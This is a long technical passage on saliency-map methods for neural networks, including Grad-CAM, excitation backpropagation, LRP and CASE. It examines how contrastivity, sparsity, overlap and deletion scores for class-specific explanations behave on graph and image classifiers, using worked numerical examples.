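In this network, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer gives the same map. The derivative of $y^c$ with respect to $F_{k,n}$ is $w_k^c/N$, so the weights differ only by a constant factor, which disappears when the maps are normalised. A variant, Grad-CAM Avg, averages the Grad-CAM maps from all three layers.

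The remaining two methods come from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. Excitation backpropagation (EB) starts with a probability of 1 at the output for the target class and passes it down through the network. Each neuron $i$ divides its probability among the neurons $j$ that feed it, in proportion to their activation $a_j$ times the connecting weight $w_{ji}$, and neurons with negative weights get nothing:

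$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{a_j \max(w_{ji}, 0)}{\sum_{m} a_m \max(w_{mi}, 0)}$$

Suppose three neurons with activations 2, 1 and 4 feed the output "elephant" with weights 3, 2 and −1. The products are 6, 2 and −4, so the first neuron gets 0.75 of the probability, the second gets 0.25 and the third gets none. The same rule applies at every layer below, until the probability reaches the input.

EB doesn't always separate classes. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, Zhang and colleagues found that the EB map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra. Their contrastive version, c-EB, adds an imaginary "non-elephant" output with all the weights' signs reversed. In the example, its weights are −3, −2 and 1, so all its probability goes to the third neuron. Subtracting its probabilities from those for "elephant" gives 0.75, 0.25 and −1. The method passes these differences down to the input and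 sets negative values there to zero, which removes whatever supports "elephant" and "non-elephant" equally.

### The two scores

Pope and colleagues compute a map for each of the two classes and normalise them together, so that the values of both maps add up to one. They then binarise the maps, which means that each node is either marked or unmarked. With $m_0$ and $m_1$ for the sets of marked nodes and $V$ for the set of all nodes, the scores are

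$$\text{contrastivity} = \frac{d_H(m_0, m_1)}{|m_0 \cup m_1|}, \qquad \text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{|m_0 \cup m_1|}{|V|}$$

The Hamming distance $d_H$ is the number of nodes on which the two maps disagree.

Suppose a molecule has ten atoms, and the heatmap for one class marks atoms 1 to 4 while the heatmap for the other marks atoms 3 to 5. Three atoms (1, 2 and 5) are marked in exactly one map, and five are marked in at least one. Contrastivity is therefore 3/5 and sparsity is 1 − 5/10 = 1/2.

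Contrastivity is a standard quantity under another name. The Jaccard index of two sets is the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union. Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, use it to compare a heatmap with the correct answer on artificial graphs. The nodes on which two maps disagree are those in the union but not in the intersection, so

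$$\text{contrastivity} = \frac{|m_0 \cup m_1| - |m_0 \cap m_1|}{|m_0 \cup m_1|} = 1 - \text{Jaccard index},$$

which is the Jaccard distance. In the example, the index is 2/5 and the distance 3/5.

Because both scores contain the union, they pull against each other. If the two maps mark $a$ and $b$ nodes, the intersection has $a + b - |m_0 \cup m_1|$ nodes, and contrastivity becomes

$$2 - \frac{a+b}{|V|\,(1 - \text{sparsity})}$$

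For maps of a given size, higher contrastivity always means lower sparsity. Two identical maps that each mark half of a molecule have a contrastivity of 0 and a sparsity of 1/2. If one of them marks the other half instead, contrastivity rises to 1 and sparsity falls to 0, although neither map is larger. So part of the trade-off between contrastivity and sparsity comes from the definitions, not the heatmap methods.

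### The results

The table gives average scores for one molecule task and one scene task. Fidelity is the drop in the network's accuracy after blanking out every node with a value above 0.01.

| Method | Fidelity, BBBP | Contrastivity, BBBP | Sparsity, BBBP | Contrastivity, indoor/outdoor | Sparsity, indoor/outdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.19 | 0.45% | 0.22% | 0.18% | 14.23% |
| CAM/Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 99.99% | 6.26% | 100.00% | 2.62% |
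| Grad-CAM Avg | 0.17 | 41.06% | 0.01% | 59.93% | 0.63% |
| EB | 0.18 | 50.87% | 40.35% | 68.35% | 64.31% |
| c-EB | 0.18 | 96.97% | 40.54% | 73.41% | 76.31% |

The other tasks look similar. Grad-CAM's contrastivity is at least 99.99% on all five, and the gradient's is below 1% on all five.

On the molecule tasks, c-EB is hardly sparser than EB. On BBBP, the subtraction raises contrastivity from 51% to 97%, but the share of unmarked atoms stays at about 40%.

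### Why Grad-CAM scores almost exactly 100%

An average of 99.99% over thousands of molecules is suspiciously good. Pope and colleagues don't discuss the reason. The explanation below is an inference from their network and training method, and confirming it would require their trained weights.

During training, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last-layer weight $w_k^c$ is $(P_c - t_c)\,e_k$, where $P_c$ is the predicted probability, $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other, and $e_k$ is the feature's average value. With two classes, both the probabilities and the targets add up to one, so the errors $P_c - t_c$ are equal and opposite. Training therefore changes the two classes' weights for each feature by equal amounts in opposite directions. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.7, the errors are −0.3 and +0.3, and a feature with an average value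 of 2 has gradients of −0.6 and +0.6.

The sum of the two weights therefore never changes. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves that, for any number of classes, the sum of each feature's weights over all classes stays constant under an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) derives the same kind of law from a symmetry. Here, the symmetry is that adding the same constant to every class's weight doesn't change the loss.

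Pope and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the size of recent gradients. With two classes, the gradients are equal in size and opposite in direction, so Adam's steps are opposite too.

Suppose a feature's two weights start at random values of 0.05 and −0.02, and training moves each by 0.5 in opposite directions. They end at 0.55 and −0.52, which still add up to 0.03 but are now nearly opposite. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) found that in networks trained for a long time, the classes' weight vectors become equally long and as far apart as possible, which for two classes means pointing in opposite directions. Pope and colleagues report only 25 passes through the data, so the argument from opposite updates is probably more relevant.

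If the two classes have opposite weights, the sums inside CAM's ReLU are also opposite. An atom with a sum of 1.7 for "crosses the barrier" has −1.7 for "doesn't cross". After the ReLU, every atom with a nonzero sum appears in exactly one of the two maps. The maps are disjoint, which makes contrastivity 100%, and together they cover nearly the whole molecule, which makes sparsity close to zero.

One could get nearly the same scores without a network by giving each atom a random positive or negative number for one class and reversing the signs for the other. The resulting maps have a contrastivity of 100% and a sparsity of 0%, compared with Grad-CAM's 99.99% and 6.26%.

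The same reasoning explains the gradient's near-zero score. The gradient method applies the ReLU, which removes negative values, before combining a node's features, whereas CAM applies it after. Suppose an atom has two input features, whose derivatives are (2, −1) for one class and (−2, 1) for the other. The positive parts are (2, 0) and (0, 1), with lengths 2 and 1, so the atom is marked in both maps. With dozens or thousands of features per node, nearly every node has some positive and some negative derivatives, so the maps overlap almost completely. This difference in when the ReLU is applied is largely why CAM and the gradient get opposite scores.

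It also fits Grad-CAM Avg. With opposite weights in the last layer, the two classes' maps are disjoint within each layer, but an atom may belong to one class in the second layer and to the other in the third. After averaging, both maps mark it. If the signs in the three layers were independent coin flips, they would all agree for a quarter of the atoms, and contrastivity would be 25%. The observed values range from 29% to 60%. An atom is unmarked only if all three layers leave it out, so sparsity should be even lower than for a single layer. It is below 1% on every task.

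In a two-class network, reversing the signs of one class's weights for c-EB gives the other class's weights, so the "non-elephant" output is the other class's output. One c-EB map is then the positive part of EB for class 1 minus EB for class 0, and the other is the positive part of the reverse subtraction, so no node can be in both. On the molecule tasks, contrastivity is about 97%, as expected with nearly opposite weights. On the scene tasks it is only 81% and 73%, which is harder to explain. The weights there may be further from opposite, although there is no sign of that in Grad-CAM's scores.

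In a two-class network, evidence for one class is evidence against the other, so it isn't wrong for the two CAM maps to be the positive and negative halves of one signed map. But because CAM can hardly fail to score 100% on contrastivity, that score is no evidence that its maps are good.

### The same predictions with a contrastivity of zero

CAM's score can also change when the model's predictions don't. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) points out that adding the same amount to every class's weight for a feature raises all the logits equally, so the softmax probabilities stay the same for every input. The CAM maps still change wherever that feature is active.

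Suppose an atom has a single active feature with value 2, and the weights for the two classes are 1 and −1. The sums are 2 and −2, so only the first class's map marks the atom. After adding 3 to both weights, the sums are 8 and 4, and both maps mark it. If the features are never negative, which excitation backpropagation also assumes, adding a large enough constant to every weight puts every active atom in both maps. Contrastivity then falls from 100% to zero, although no prediction changes.

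Ordinary training doesn't produce such a shift, since it keeps the sum of the weights constant. The high score therefore results partly from where the weights started and how the optimiser moved them.

As a remedy, Oh and Noh train a second output layer that makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, and compute the maps from that layer. When a ResNet-50 received only the highlighted parts of photographs of 200 bird species, this reduced the average fall in its confidence from 44% to 14%. It would probably not help with the two-class problem, because "does it cross the barrier?" and "does it fail to cross?" are the same question with the answers reversed. Separately trained outputs should therefore again have roughly opposite weights.

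### Where to draw the line between marked and unmarked

Both scores depend on the threshold above which a node counts as marked. Pope and colleagues give a threshold of 0.01 for fidelity and 0 for a separate analysis of which groups of atoms recur in the maps, but they give none for contrastivity or sparsity.

The choice can determine the result. For example, a four-atom molecule could have values of 0.5, 0.3, 0.14 and 0.06 for class A and the same values in reverse order for class B.

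| Threshold | Marked for A | Marked for B | Contrastivity | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |

CAM maps with opposite weights are disjoint at any threshold, so their contrastivity stays at 100%, while their sparsity can take almost any value.

A worked example in the *Supplementary* by Pope, Kolouri and colleagues suggests that they may not have used one threshold throughout. It shows the CAM maps for a BBBP molecule with 29 atoms. The maps mark 14 atoms in total, with no overlap, so contrastivity is 1 and sparsity is 15/29, or 52%. The average sparsity for CAM on that task is 6.26%, with a standard deviation of 7.83. The example is almost six standard deviations above the average, so either the molecule is very unusual or its maps were made with a higher threshold.

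A fixed threshold also affects large and small graphs differently. Because the values of both maps together add up to one, the average value is 0.017 for a molecule with 29 atoms (58 values) and 0.005 for a scene with 100 objects (200 values). With a threshold of 0.01, a node of average importance is marked in the molecule but not in the scene. If that was the threshold used, this difference may explain why the gradient's sparsity is about 0.2% on molecules but 12% to 14% on scenes.

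Later research on graphs has not settled on a threshold. Simpson and colleagues complain that the literature doesn't specify one, and use 0.8 after rescaling each map to the range 0 to 1. *QGraphLIME* (2025) marks every node with at least a tenth of the map's highest value. On the map for class A above, the first rule marks one of the four atoms and gives a sparsity of 0.75, while the second marks all four and gives 0. Scores computed directly from the map's values, such as the Gini index, don't need a threshold.

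### Choosing a method

Pope and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM for graphs of moderate size and suggest c-EB for large graphs, where nobody can inspect every node. They consider the gradient unsuitable for explaining a particular class, even though it has the highest fidelity.

The case for Grad-CAM is weaker than it looks because it rests mainly on contrastivity, which the method achieves almost automatically in a two-class network. Pope and colleagues also credit it with the second-highest fidelity, but that holds on only one of the five tasks, or two excluding Grad-CAM Avg. On BBBP it ties for last, and on TOX21 it is last, with a fidelity of 0.11 against the gradient's 0.53.

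Fidelity scores are hard to compare across methods, because methods that mark more nodes blank out more of the input. On molecules, the gradient marks nearly every atom, and blanking out that many is bound to hurt the network's accuracy, even if the map's ranking of the atoms is useless.

More sparsity isn't always better either. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, a companion paper on the molecule tasks, looked for functional groups, the clusters of atoms that give a molecule its chemical properties. The c-EB maps were too sparse to capture a whole benzene ring, and Grad-CAM did better. They suggest that the best level of sparsity depends on the application. (The paper prints the same scores as the original, digit for digit, but reports 100 passes through the training data where the original reports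 25, so one of the two descriptions is presumably wrong.)

Grad-CAM picked out some chemically plausible groups. Its explanations for BBBP often included halogens such as chlorine and fluorine, which earlier experiments had linked to crossing the blood-brain barrier. This agreement is better evidence for the maps than their contrastivity, though a few matches with known chemistry can't show how often the maps are right.

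Simpson and colleagues found the opposite problem on artificial graphs where they knew which nodes were important. The version of Integrated Gradients with the highest average sparsity failed to find those nodes, while their own method, whose maps were slightly less sparse, found them. They note that sparsity does not account for the contents of the explanation.

*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, recommends against using contrastivity, on the grounds that the score assumes explanations for different classes should differ a lot, when the classes may share patterns. This is a good objection for tasks with many classes, but a weaker one for tasks with two, where a pattern that raises both logits equally has no effect on the prediction. Dembinsky and colleagues still include contrastivity in their review, as the two-class case of a family of measures that compare maps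 across classes.

The survey keeps sparsity, but measures it on one map at a time and uses it to make other comparisons fair. Every method marks the same share of the graph, and the score is the fall in the predicted probability after the marked part is removed. With 30% marked on BBBP, the fall was 0.204 for Grad-CAM and 0.121 for a random choice. GNNExplainer and GNN-LRP, both designed for graphs, did worse than random, at 0.106 and 0.086. SubgraphX, which explains a prediction with a whole subgraph instead of separate nodes, did best, at 0.452.

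So Grad-CAM's maps do contain some information about what the network uses, which could not have been inferred from its 99.99%. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) still compares methods at equal sparsity, testing what happens when the marked nodes are removed and when only they remain. It cautions that the altered graphs may differ from those the network was trained on, so the results are better for comparing methods than for judging whether an explanation is correct.

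## One image, two labels: how far the maps of an image classifier overlap

Grad-CAM's contrastivity was near-perfect on graphs because there were only two classes, and training pushes their weights in opposite directions. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes, and two dog breeds can both have large positive weights for the same features, so their maps can overlap a lot or a little.

### Can people tell which class a map explains?

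Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people can tell which category a map was made for. They took photographs that each contain objects of exactly two categories, such as a dog and a cat, and made a map for each category with two networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet. Then they showed the maps to 43 online workers and asked which of the two objects each map depicted. The test covered 90 image-category pairs, with nine ratings for each.

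The workers were right 44.44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation and 53.33% with Deconvolution, a similar method that also blocks negative signals passing back through the network. Multiplying either map by the Grad-CAM map raised their accuracy to 61.23%.

Guessing between two options gives 50%, so people learned nothing useful about the class from the Guided Backpropagation maps. This is expected, since the method's maps are nearly the same for both classes. A score of 61% is also unimpressive, because two different objects in one photograph are an easy case, where a coarse blob on the correct side is enough. The workers never saw a plain Grad-CAM map, only its product with another map.

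### Why some maps lose the class on the way down

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, replaced the human judges with SSIM, the structural similarity index from the weight-randomisation tests. On 200 ImageNet photographs, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The similarity was very close to 1 for one group of methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest.

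The methods in the first group replace the gradient with their own rules for passing relevance down through the network. They include Guided Backpropagation, excitation backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). In one example, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" look identical.

Sixt and colleagues have a mathematical explanation for part of this group. Excitation backpropagation and one variant of LRP both pass relevance down through positive weights only. The shares of relevance at layer $l$ form a matrix $Z_l^+$ with no negative entries, and the map is a product of such matrices:

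$$r = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+\, v_c$$

The vector $v_c$ picks out the target class and is the only part that differs between classes for a given photograph.

In a toy network with two neurons per layer, the first neuron always passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first neuron below and 0.3 to the second. The second neuron passes 0.4 to the first neuron below and 0.6 to the second. All the relevance for "dog" starts on the first neuron, and all the relevance for "cat" starts on the second.

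| Layers passed | Relevance for "dog" | Relevance for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |
| 4 | 0.575, 0.425 | 0.567, 0.433 |

Each layer mixes the relevance with positive weights, which brings the two vectors closer together. Geometrically, the columns of the first matrix span a cone. Any positive combination of them stays inside the cone, and every further matrix narrows the cone.

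Sixt and colleagues prove that a long enough product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank one, $C = c\,\gamma^T$. (The matrices must settle down to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal.) Multiplying by any class vector gives

$$C v_c = c\,(\gamma^T v_c),$$

which is the same vector $c$ times a single number. Rescaling the map for display removes the number, and with it everything the map could have said about the class.

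Real networks are deep enough for this to matter. In a simulation with matrices of the sizes found in VGG-16, the columns became identical up to rounding error after seven multiplications. Convolutions slow this convergence because they mix only neighbouring positions. Sixt and colleagues also tested actual networks by propagating pairs of random vectors down from the upper layers and measuring the cosine similarity of the resulting vectors. It reached at least 0.99 for every modified method except DeepLIFT and the version of LRP that is equivalent to gradient times input.

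DeepLIFT passes down differences from a reference image and lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues kept the two apart, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that the missing negative values cause the convergence. Guided Backpropagation fails for a different reason, which Nie and colleagues analysed.

The argument also helps explain the graph results. The excitation backpropagation maps for the two classes overlapped only partly there, probably because three graph layers are too few for the maps to converge.

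Contrastive versions of these methods increase the difference between class maps without removing the cause of their similarity. Contrastive LRP subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the target. In the toy network, subtracting "cat" from "dog" after four layers leaves 0.008 and −0.008, which would look as strong as any other map after rescaling. Contrastive excitation backpropagation introduces negative values, but only in the last layer. Sixt and colleagues agree that it responds more to the class, but expect this response to disappear in a network with more fully connected layers.

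They suggest that people overlooked the problem because the usual datasets have one object per photograph, so nobody had reason to ask for a second map. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes reading such maps as pictures of the input information the network used, not as scores for the pixels. Read this way, the maps may be useful for some purposes, but not for explaining why the network chose one class over another.

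Grad-CAM avoids the convergence problem, one cause of identical maps, because it takes its map directly from a late layer. But the same feature maps can still have high weights for two classes.

### Five distances, five verdicts

Comparing two maps requires choosing the classes and a distance measure. Dembinsky and colleagues found only five publications that introduced or varied a measure of this kind, against 75 for the family that includes deletion tests. The five use different pairs of classes. Some compare the most likely class with the least likely, Sixt and colleagues used a random class, and Pope and colleagues had only two classes to choose from. An unrelated class is an easy test, and the runner-up is usually harder because it tends to resemble the most likely class.

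Nor do they agree on the distance. The five publications use set overlap, L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences), rank correlation and SSIM. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which treats each map as a probability distribution, has since joined them:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The choice of similarity measure can change which of two "cat" maps counts as closer to a "dog" map. Suppose the "dog" map has values 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on four patches. The first "cat" map, the flattened one, keeps the same order but has more even values (0.31, 0.27, 0.23, 0.19). The second, the swapped one, exchanges the values of the top two patches (0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1). SSIM is computed here with the four patches as one window and without the small constants.

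| Measure | Flattened map | Swapped map | Further from "dog" | What the measure ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the top patch | 100% | 0% | swapped | the size of the values, and every patch below the cut |
| Rank correlation | 1.0 | 0.8 | swapped | the size of the values |
| L2 distance | 0.134 | 0.141 | swapped, barely | the order of the patches |
| SSIM | 0.69 | 0.80 | flattened | whether a difference is signal or noise |
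| KL divergence | 0.041 | 0.029 | flattened | differences on patches where the first map is near zero |

All of these measures except SSIM treat the image as an unordered list of pixels, so a small highlight that moves a few pixels along the dog's nose can count as much as one that moves from the dog to the cat. L2 distance also depends on how the maps are scaled beforehand. KL divergence requires nonnegative values, becomes infinite if the second map is zero where the first is not, and depends on the order of the maps. For (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), it is 0.51 in that order and 0.37 in reverse.

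In *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI*, Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues (2025) applied KL divergence to language models that classify film reviews and tweets by sentiment, where the map gives each word a number. On the largest model, DeBERTa-xlarge, LRP had the highest contrastivity on film reviews, at 0.94. LIME, which fits a simple model to predictions on altered copies of the text, scored 0.58, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.39. Displaying the attention weights directly scored 0.04, perhaps because those weights hardly depend on the class being explained.

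LRP won on contrastivity but did worse than LIME on two other scores. On the same model and reviews, LRP's word scores changed by an average of 0.91 after slight changes to the text, compared with 0.009 for LIME. Its agreement with words that human experts had marked was 0.20, compared with 0.97 for LIME. The instability that gives LRP different maps for two nearly identical reviews may also explain why its maps for two classes differ. Mersha and colleagues average contrastivity with three other scores, which at least stops a method from winning on contrast alone.

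### The top 5% of pixels for the two likeliest classes

The most detailed comparison for photographs comes from Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*. For each photograph they computed one map for the class that the network considered likeliest and another for the runner-up. They kept the top 5% of pixels in each map and calculated the share that the two sets have in common:

$$F = \frac{|T_1 \cap T_2|}{k}$$

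Here $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the two sets and $k$ is the number of pixels in each. An overlap of 50% corresponds to a contrastivity of 67% on the measure of Pope and colleagues, which divides by the size of the union of the sets instead of by $k$.

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 pixels, so the top 5% of each map is about 2,500 pixels. But a Grad-CAM map from a ResNet-50 is computed on a 7 by 7 grid and then enlarged, so those pixels cover the area of only about two and a half grid cells. The test therefore mostly checks whether the two maps peak in the same place.

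A method passes if its median overlap is significantly below 50%, according to a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test subtracts 50 from every overlap, ranks the differences by size while ignoring their signs, and compares the rank totals of the positive and negative differences. With overlaps of 10%, 20%, 30%, 45% and 60%, the differences are −40, −30, −20, −5 and +10. The only positive difference has rank 2, and the ranks of the negative ones add up to 13. If positive and negative signs were equally likely, a positive total of 2 or less would occur in 3 of 32 cases, so the p-value is 0.094. Five photographs are too few to get below the usual 0.05 in this example, but with several hundred, even a small deviation from 50% can be significant.

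Williamson and colleagues sampled 1,000 validation photographs for each network and kept those it classified correctly. They tested Grad-CAM, four relatives and their own method, CASE. All six take a weighted sum of late feature maps and differ mainly in how they choose the weights. ScoreCAM, for instance, masks the photograph with each feature map and records the class score. The table gives the p-values on ImageNet, where a value below 0.05 counts as a pass.

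| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| AblationCAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| ScoreCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

Only ScoreCAM and CASE passed on ResNet-50. Grad-CAM passed on one of the four networks, and CASE was the only method to pass on all four.

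### The DenseNet exception

Every method passed on DenseNet-201. To check whether this was luck, Williamson and colleagues retrained the network five times with different random seeds on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, and every method passed each time.

The result depended on the layer, however. They had computed the maps at the network's final convolutional layer. When they used the normalisation layer just before the classifier instead, only ScoreCAM and CASE still passed, and the other four methods had p-values of 1.

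Their explanation is that the convolutional layer is sparse and selective. Fewer than 20 of its feature maps are active for a typical class, compared with about 1,050 in the normalisation layer. But the layers differ greatly in size. In the standard DenseNet-201, each convolutional layer of this kind adds only 32 feature maps to those from earlier layers, and the classifier receives 1,920 in total. The convolutional layer is therefore no sparser as a proportion, with nearly 20 of 32 maps active compared with 1,050 of 1,920.

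A simpler reading is that the maps from the convolutional layer cover only 32 of the 1,920 feature maps that reach the classifier, or less than 2%. The two classes may well differ there, but most of the evidence for both bypasses that layer. If so, the maps that passed describe a small part of the network, while those that failed describe nearly all of what the classifier receives. Selvaraju and colleagues had already found that Grad-CAM's ability to separate classes varies by layer, so an overlap score means little unless the layer is named.

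### What a pass or a fail is worth

A program that drew random maps, ignoring both the photograph and the network, would easily pass this test, with a p-value below 0.0001. Two unrelated maps of pure noise share about 5% of their top pixels on average (125 out of 2,500), which is far below 50%, and the figure hardly varies from one photograph to the next.

A blank map might pass as well. Williamson and colleagues note that ScoreCAM often gives identical or absent explanations in their ResNet examples, yet it passes on ResNet. The "top 5%" of a map that is zero everywhere depends on how the software breaks ties, and those pixels may not overlap the peak of the other map. This could explain some of ScoreCAM's success, but we would need to count the blank maps to know.

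A useful control would be the overlap between two maps for the same class, computed on slightly different copies of the photograph. If that overlap is 95% and the overlap between classes is 40%, the class affects the map. If both are 40%, the method is just unstable.

A fail is just as hard to interpret. Williamson and colleagues conclude that many methods give nearly identical maps for different classes, but the test can't establish that. A p-value of 1 means that overlaps above 50% clearly outweigh those below, and overlaps of either 60% or 99% would produce it. Grad-CAM's p-value of 0.87 on ConvNeXt is even weaker evidence, compatible with a median overlap close to 50%. The histograms in their appendix are more informative than the p-values because they show the overlaps themselves.

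*HIVE* provides other evidence that Grad-CAM maps aren't all alike, since its participants did much better than chance when they used the maps to tell which bird species the network had predicted.

Another weakness of the Wilcoxon test is that it only tests the median if the overlaps are spread symmetrically around it. Suppose 60% of the photographs have an overlap of 55% and the other 40% have none. The median is 55%, but the photographs with no overlap are much further from 50% and get the highest ranks, so with enough photographs the method passes anyway. Lopsided results like this are plausible when the score mostly depends on whether two peaks coincide.

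High overlap can also be correct, for example when a network recognises two animals by their fur. Such cases are probably common here, because ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, and the two most likely classes for a photograph of a dog are often both breeds. Williamson and colleagues write that maps for unrelated classes should differ more than maps for related ones, but they apply the same 50% threshold to every pair. Plotting the overlap against the similarity of the two classes would show whether a method's maps reflect what the network uses or fail to separate any classes.

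### How CASE removes the overlap

CASE starts from Grad-CAM and takes out what the target class shares with its rivals. A table of the network's past mistakes gives the classes that it most often confuses with the target, and the main experiments use three. CASE computes the gradient of each rival's logit with respect to the late feature maps and averages them into $\bar\gamma$. From the target's gradient $\gamma_u$ it then subtracts the part that points along this average:

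$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle \gamma_u, \bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

The remainder replaces the usual gradient, and the other steps are the same as in Grad-CAM.

Suppose a network has two feature maps. The fur map is 1 all over the dog, and the flat-face map is 1 only on the head. "Boxer" has gradients of 3 for fur and 2 for flat face, and "bull mastiff" has 3 and 1. Each breed is the other's only rival. The subtraction leaves "boxer" with −0.3 for fur and 0.9 for flat face, and "bull mastiff" with 0.46 and −0.69.

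| Class | Grad-CAM, head | Grad-CAM, body | CASE, head | CASE, body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxer | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bull mastiff | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.46 |

Both Grad-CAM maps peak on the head, so their top regions overlap completely. The top regions of the two CASE maps do not overlap, even though they come from the same network and photograph.

The separation follows from the geometry. If two classes with gradients $\gamma_u$ and $\gamma_v$ are each other's only rivals, then

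$$\cos(\gamma_u^{\perp}, \gamma_v^{\perp}) = -\cos(\gamma_u, \gamma_v)$$

In the example, a cosine of 0.96 becomes −0.96. The more similarly the network treats two classes, the more opposite their CASE weights become. When the weights are nearly opposite, the maps barely overlap, as in a two-class graph network. Averaging three rivals weakens the effect, and the runner-up isn't always among them. But much of CASE's low overlap comes from how its weights are constructed, so passing the overlap test is weak evidence that its maps are right.

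The bull mastiff's map in the example is misleading. CASE marks the body, but the two breeds have the same gradient for fur, so the body doesn't favour either of them. The flat face favours the boxer, so nothing in the photograph supports "bull mastiff" over "boxer". CASE still marks the body because it subtracts a rescaled copy of the boxer's gradient. Subtracting the gradient itself would have left 0 for fur and −1 for a flat face, and the map would have been empty.

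Williamson and colleagues checked whether any two gradients were so similar that almost nothing remained after the subtraction. They divided the length of the remainder by the length of the original gradient and looked for ratios below one in a million. None of the 4,774 maps had a ratio below even one in ten thousand. But these thresholds catch only a near-total loss, so a map made from the last 1% of the gradient would pass the check and, after rescaling, look as strong as any other.

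### What deletion adds

Williamson and colleagues also tested faithfulness by removing the top 5% of pixels and measuring how much the probability of the correct class fell. The table shows the average fall, so higher is better.

| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.192 | 0.113 | 0.136 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.187 | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.102 |
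| LayerCAM | 0.169 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.154 |
| AblationCAM | 0.170 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.135 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.206 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.147 |
| CASE | 0.205 | 0.116 | 0.141 | 0.132 |

On ConvNeXt, CASE did significantly better than LayerCAM and AblationCAM. On DenseNet and ResNet, it did not differ significantly from any other method. On VGG, LayerCAM and ScoreCAM beat it significantly. (The text of *CASE* names Grad-CAM++ as a third winner on VGG, but its own figures put Grad-CAM++ well below CASE.)

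Williamson and colleagues attribute the VGG result to CASE's purpose. CASE deliberately discards pixels that support several classes at once, even though those pixels can matter a great deal to the network's confidence. The researchers recommend CASE for finding what separates two plausible classes, and other methods for finding the pixels whose removal hurts the prediction most. That advice is reasonable, but it means this deletion test can't confirm that CASE finds what separates classes.

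The comparison also has no random map, so it is hard to say whether a fall of 0.13 is large. On ResNet, the six methods are within 0.01 of each other, even though two passed the overlap test and four failed.

Part of the reason may be that the deletion test used only the maps for the correct class. CASE can lower the overlap by moving the runner-up's map, as it did with the bull mastiff, while leaving the winner's map largely unchanged. Testing whether the runner-up's map marks pixels that support the runner-up would require deleting those pixels and measuring the change in the runner-up's score.

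## Why this class and not that one: testing contrast by deleting pixels

One can test a map for class contrast by deleting the pixels it marks and measuring how the probabilities of both classes change. If the pixels favour "boxer" over "bull mastiff", deleting them should move the network towards "bull mastiff". Two random maps would score well on a test that only checks whether maps differ, but they would do badly on this one.

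A test like this is necessary for maps that directly show the difference between two classes, because these maps come in opposite pairs that never overlap, even when they are wrong.

### Subtracting one class from another

The simplest contrastive map explains the difference between two logits. Elisha and colleagues give a version of Grad-CAM for this, which uses the gradient of $y^a - y^b$ in place of the gradient of one logit. Each feature map's weight is then the difference between its usual Grad-CAM weights for classes $a$ and $b$:

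$$M^{a,b} = \sum_k \big(\alpha_k^a - \alpha_k^b\big)\, A^k$$

They leave out the final ReLU because negative values now mark evidence for $b$. Every step is linear, so the result is the map for $a$ minus the map for $b$. In the earlier example of the two breeds, "boxer" had 5 on the dog's head and 3 on its body, and "bull mastiff" had 4 and 3. The difference is 1 on the head and 0 on the body. With the classes swapped, the difference is −1 and 0. This correctly shows that nothing in the photograph favours "bull mastiff", whereas CASE had marked the body.

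The subtraction also solves the problem Oh and Noh raised, because adding the same amount to every class's weights changes the single-class maps but not the difference between them.

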